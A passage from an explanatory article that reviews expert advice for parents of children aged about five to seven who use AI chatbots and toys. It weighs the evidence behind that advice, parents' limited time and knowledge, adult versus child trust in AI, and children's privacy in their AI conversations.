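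The paediatrician Joanna Parga-Belinkie gave similar advice on the American Academy of Pediatrics' podcast, ParentsTogether reports. She strongly recommended that the youngest children not interact with AI bots, and stressed how much children's development depends on relationships with people. Her recommendation carries less weight than a formal Academy policy would.

Other experts focus on how families use the technology. The University of Cambridge team that studied Gabbo advises parents to research a toy before buying it, play with it alongside the child, talk about what it says and how the child feels about it, and keep it in a shared room. Lauren Girouard told PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) that children can learn information from technology by preschool age. A year earlier, on the Parenting Understood podcast, she advised parents to use technology with their children and discuss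 it with curiosity rather than alarm.

*AI Social Companions and Youth*, a March 2026 tip sheet from Children and Screens, advises parents of children aged 6 and over to consider banning AI companions. It also recommends setting device-free times and places, and helping children see AI as a tool rather than a friend. *What is AI and is it safe?*, written by Peckham for the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, introduces parents to the risks and benefits of AI. Internet Matters also offers a guide to talking about AI with children of different ages.

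| Advice | Who gives it | Evidence at about five to seven |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbots at five | Common Sense Media | Expert judgement |
| Use AI with the child | Common Sense Media, University of Cambridge, Parenting Understood | An adult's questions improve story comprehension; effect on overtrust untested |
| Keep AI toys in shared rooms | University of Cambridge | Expert judgement |
| Teach that AI is a tool and not a friend | Children and Screens | Expert judgement |
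| Check answers against other sources | Michigan Public | Indirect, from one kind of short experiment |
| Don't rely on parental controls | Children and Screens | Product tests found gaps in the controls |

Agreement among these organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of their advice comes from a few researchers. Girouard speaks to PBS News and Parenting Understood and writes for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, while Xu advises readers of UNICEF and Michigan Public. Both know the subject well, but a parent who finds the same tip on five websites may be hearing it from two people. In WHYY's *How does AI affect child development?*, researchers who published a review in *Pediatrics* describe the present situation as a "natural experiment" in which people are still working out how the tools might be useful.

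The Cambridge advice is untested but may still be good. Keeping a toy in the kitchen takes almost no effort and lets a parent hear when a child tells it that she is sad. However, some families moved the storytelling robot ELLA to a bedroom because household noise interfered with it. If a toy works properly only in a quiet room, parents who follow the advice will have to turn off the television or accept more mistakes.

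A ban on AI at age five is harder to judge. Children as young as three learned from the reading partners that Xu's team built, so banning all AI would rule out some products supported by evidence. Common Sense Media's advice is about chatbots, however, and no experiment has found that five-year-olds benefit from using ChatGPT alone. Until one does, a family loses little by waiting, especially if someone has time to answer the child's questions.

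### Time, trust and knowledge

Many parents don't have time to look into each question. The fish question might take five minutes, and a child who asks ten such questions a day would need nearly an hour. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* (2025) reports that many parents already use chatbots to ease the stress of parenting, partly by satisfying their children's curiosity. A mother who hands over the phone so she can cook dinner can't also discuss the answer with her child.

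The mother could choose one question a day, or ask her daughter about it later, "What did it tell you about fish?" The daughter may not remember the answer exactly, but she will have to put it in her own words, and her mother may notice if something is wrong. It is unknown whether one question a day is enough to form a habit.

Parents may also trust conversational AI more than their children do. Adults trusted the voice assistant Xiaoai much more than children did, and in the word-guessing game they were slower to give up on a partner who kept making mistakes. A young child may sometimes doubt an answer that a parent has accepted, although the standard advice assumes that the parent is the sceptic.

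Warnings for parents can also mislead by overstating how often chatbots are wrong. Brookings' *Helping kids question what AI tells them* (2026) says that about a third of an OpenAI model's answers in one test of factual questions about people contained false information. The figure comes from a 2025 article and covers only one model and one kind of question, so it is a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would be wrong about fish. A parent who expects a third of answers to be false may stop believing the warning after a week of correct ones.

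Knowledge of AI is also uneven among parents and professionals. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *AI Knocking* (2024), a parent of children aged 3 and 6 said they weren't very familiar with AI and expected to learn about it "as we go". Nearly half of the early-years staff whom the Cambridge team surveyed didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children.

Parents can ask a child what she thinks, or look something up with her, without understanding language models. Looking something up does require another source, which is harder to provide for families without children's books at home and for parents who can't read the language the books are in. A teacher or librarian can help, but probably not at the moment a child asks a question at home.

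### When the child wants privacy

A six-year-old is unlikely to mind if her father reads what she told her AI toy. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), Girouard and Susan Gelman describe studies in which people aged 4 and over judged whether it was acceptable to track the location of someone else's belongings. Until about 11, children thought almost entirely about how useful tracking is for finding lost things and showed no unease, while adults consistently disliked it. Children also tended to blame the user for what happened to information online. One reasoned that if people put it there, "then they know".

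Parents can't take a young child's lack of objection as informed agreement, because she doesn't yet understand what she might object to. They have to think about her privacy for her, including what information the AI company keeps about her.

Among the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed, those with younger children more often asked for full transcripts, while those with teenagers preferred alerts. The researchers would limit access further by making privacy the default, with parents seeing more only for a stated reason and a limited time. That seems right for a teenager, who may ask a chatbot something she is too embarrassed to ask at home. For a six-year-old, though, it could keep parents from hearing about troubles they need to know about.

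Parents and experts also differ over what should cause alarm. Yu and colleagues showed eight parents and 13 specialists in developmental psychology real conversations between young people aged 13 to 21 and AI companions. The parents tended to react to a single worrying remark, while the specialists looked for patterns, such as growing dependence. The specialists' approach would suit younger children too. A girl who tells her toy once that she loves it is probably playing, but if she tells it about every quarrel at school and never tells her parents, they should find out why.

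Parents who want their child to keep talking to them have to be careful how they use what they read in the child's conversations with an AI. Wen and colleagues interviewed 13 pairs of parents and teenagers, and the teenagers wanted a say in how an AI system shared information about their safety with their parents. The same paper cites research in which children hid important things because they feared being judged. A six-year-old can learn that fear too. If her father reads her question about fish in an AI toy's log and repeats it to his friends as a joke, she may take such questions to the toy instead of him because it won't laugh at her.
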